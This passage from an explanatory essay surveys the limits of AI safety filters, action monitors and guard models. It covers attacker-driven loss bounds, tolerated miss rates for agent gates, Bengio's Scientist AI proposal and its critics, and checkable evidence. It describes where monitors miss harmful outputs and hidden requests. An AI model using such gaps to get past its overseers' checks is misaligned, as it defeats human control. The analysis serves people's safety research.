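A low average error also gives little protection from attackers, because they choose their prompts. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at no less than:

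α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses by attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the least harm such an output does. With invented figures of ten attackers in a million uses, a 5% chance of success and $1 million of harm, the average loss is at least 50 cents per use. The same bound holds for decidable policies. An operator who wants to reduce that loss has to test the filter against attackers, because σ can't be measured from ordinary traffic.

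### Watching actions instead of reading text

The program that looks for an odd perfect number is hard to judge in advance, but a monitor can simply let it run and stop it if it is about to delete a file. If the program never finds one, it never deletes anything, and the monitor never interferes.

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists whenever the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. The set of sequences that include deleting a file is decidable. The monitor only needs to recognise whether the next action deletes a file, whereas no filter can always work out from a program's text alone whether it will ever delete one. The shields described earlier rely on the same advantage.

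The monitor has to see every action and be able to stop it, and someone has to define the harm as a list of actions. Often they can't. Sending a file is an ordinary action, but the file's contents may be harmful. The monitor then has to judge a text before letting it out, which is the same problem a filter faces.

A developer can also get exact enforcement by restricting what the model writes. The developer can require every program to finish within a number of steps that the filter can calculate from the program's text, so that the filter can run each program and see what it does. Or the developer can require the model to supply a proof that its program is safe, which the filter then checks. Either restriction rules out some useful programs.

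### From "not perfect" to "costly"

Every real model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. Amer and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because a big enough table could list the correct verdict for every output and so filter perfectly. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table would need 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries just to cover texts of 1,000 tokens. Training usually doesn't shorten the table. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes deployed systems as combining filters of limited power with training that makes forbidden outputs unlikely but still possible.

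For real models, the practical question is how much computation a good filter needs. Ball and colleagues address this question, but their answer assumes that the filter is outside the model, and an activation probe is inside it. If a model unlocks a hidden request and acts on it, the request must first appear in the model's own computation, which a probe can read with almost no extra processing. The theorem about fast prompt filters therefore doesn't apply to probes, though no theorem guarantees that a probe will recognise the request.

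Where the proofs apply, a filter must either miss some harm or block some harmless work. An operator who accepts a few misses may lose hardly any legitimate work. The loss becomes severe when a law or company policy requires that a system never produce a certain kind of content and defines that content by its meaning or effects. Amer and colleagues recommend writing such rules as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. They also warn against treating every extra block as a gain in safety, because the blocked answer might have been a warning somebody needed.

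*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) shows how a tolerated rate could work for agents. Suppose an operator will accept something unsafe happening in a share δ of tasks, and each task has H steps. The operator tests the gate on examples of violations and sets the threshold so that the gate misses at most δ/H of them. For a limit of 1% over 200 steps, that is 0.005%, or one violation in 20,000. The 17% that Claude Code's auto mode missed is thousands of times higher. The requirement is pessimistic because it assumes that every step could be a violation, and the paper also gives a certificate for whole tasks that avoids dividing by H. The guarantee holds only while new violations resemble the examples, and an attacker will try to produce violations that differ from them.

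The same paper proves that a detector's error rates on recorded runs don't determine how many harmless actions it will block in use. After a block, one agent may carry on safely while another tries something harmful. The second agent needs further blocks, and some of those will stop harmless actions. An operator has to measure how many harmless actions are blocked with the real agent running behind the gate.

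### Can a weaker guard supervise a stronger model?

Ball and colleagues require the filter to be faster than the model because an equally powerful filter could do the model's job. People had already debated a version of this problem in 2023, over a proposal to put a small AI, trained to have good values, in charge of a large language model trained only to predict text. The small AI would handle all contact with the outside world and use the large one for difficult thinking. Supporters hoped that a small AI would be easier to train well and could query the large model about human values when needed.

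Critics replied that the most dangerous plans may have effects too subtle for people to judge. The small AI would either miss those effects too or have to become superhuman itself, and then its own values would be a concern. They still thought the arrangement might provide some extra time by making systems slightly more capable than today's safe to use.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a more ambitious guard called Scientist AI. It would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. Before another AI acts, the guard would consider each plausible reading of the safety rules, estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. When its estimate is uncertain, it would use a stricter threshold. The proposal requires the guard to be at least as capable as the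 AI it monitors, so that the AI can't easily bypass it.

Ball and colleagues object that, by their theorem about output filters, even a stronger guard can miss harmful outputs. They add that people can sometimes learn how harmful an action is only by carrying it out. A weaker guard would also miss hidden requests in prompts. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the guard is just as capable and probably costs about as much to run.

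Bengio's group has a reasonable answer to the last question. It expects other people to build risky agents whatever it recommends, and those agents will need a guard. For its own systems, though, the group has more or less accepted the point. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with no separate untrusted model. Ordinary code that people can inspect organises the work, relies on the predictor for intelligence, and uses the same predictor to check the results.

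The check compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% with an answer and 0.01% without one. Answering raises the odds about tenfold, so a system with a threefold limit would withhold the answer. If a patient is in serious danger whatever the system does, answering doesn't raise the odds, so the system gives the answer. A simpler rule based only on the total chance of harm would withhold advice from the people in most danger.

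Bengio and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the training process, a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the limit would be one in 10,000, but the paper doesn't estimate either number for a real system. The paper also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computation, and hostile queries, so it doesn't answer Ball and colleagues, whose theorems about prompts all concern hostile queries. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one layer among several partly independent controls, which seems wiser than relying on it alone. Today's predictors are also far from good enough for the role, since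 Zhao and colleagues found that the predictors' forecasts of safety became substantially worse further into the future.

Another reply to the dilemma is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 is right. Time-lock puzzles work the other way round, because the sender makes one quickly and the checker needs a long time to open it. The two cases differ in whether the producer wants the check to succeed. A guard can therefore block any serious action unless the agent supplies evidence that the guard is able to check. Lean's kernel checks the work of far more capable systems this way. Bengio and colleagues use a looser version, in which one component proposes the steps of an argument and the predictor estimates how likely each step is to be true. This rule also blocks good actions for which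 no such evidence exists. For example, nobody can write a formal proof that a business plan treats clients fairly.

A guard may also need only a narrow skill. To protect a bank account, it has to know which payments the owner has approved, but it doesn't have to be able to write the software the agent is working on, so it can't replace the agent. It still has to be good within its own field, as Anthropic found when its small classifiers wrongly blocked many graduate-level chemistry questions. The dilemma is hardest to escape when the harm could come from anywhere. To judge a business plan for a hospital, a guard would have to understand medicine, law, money and people about as well as the model that wrote it.
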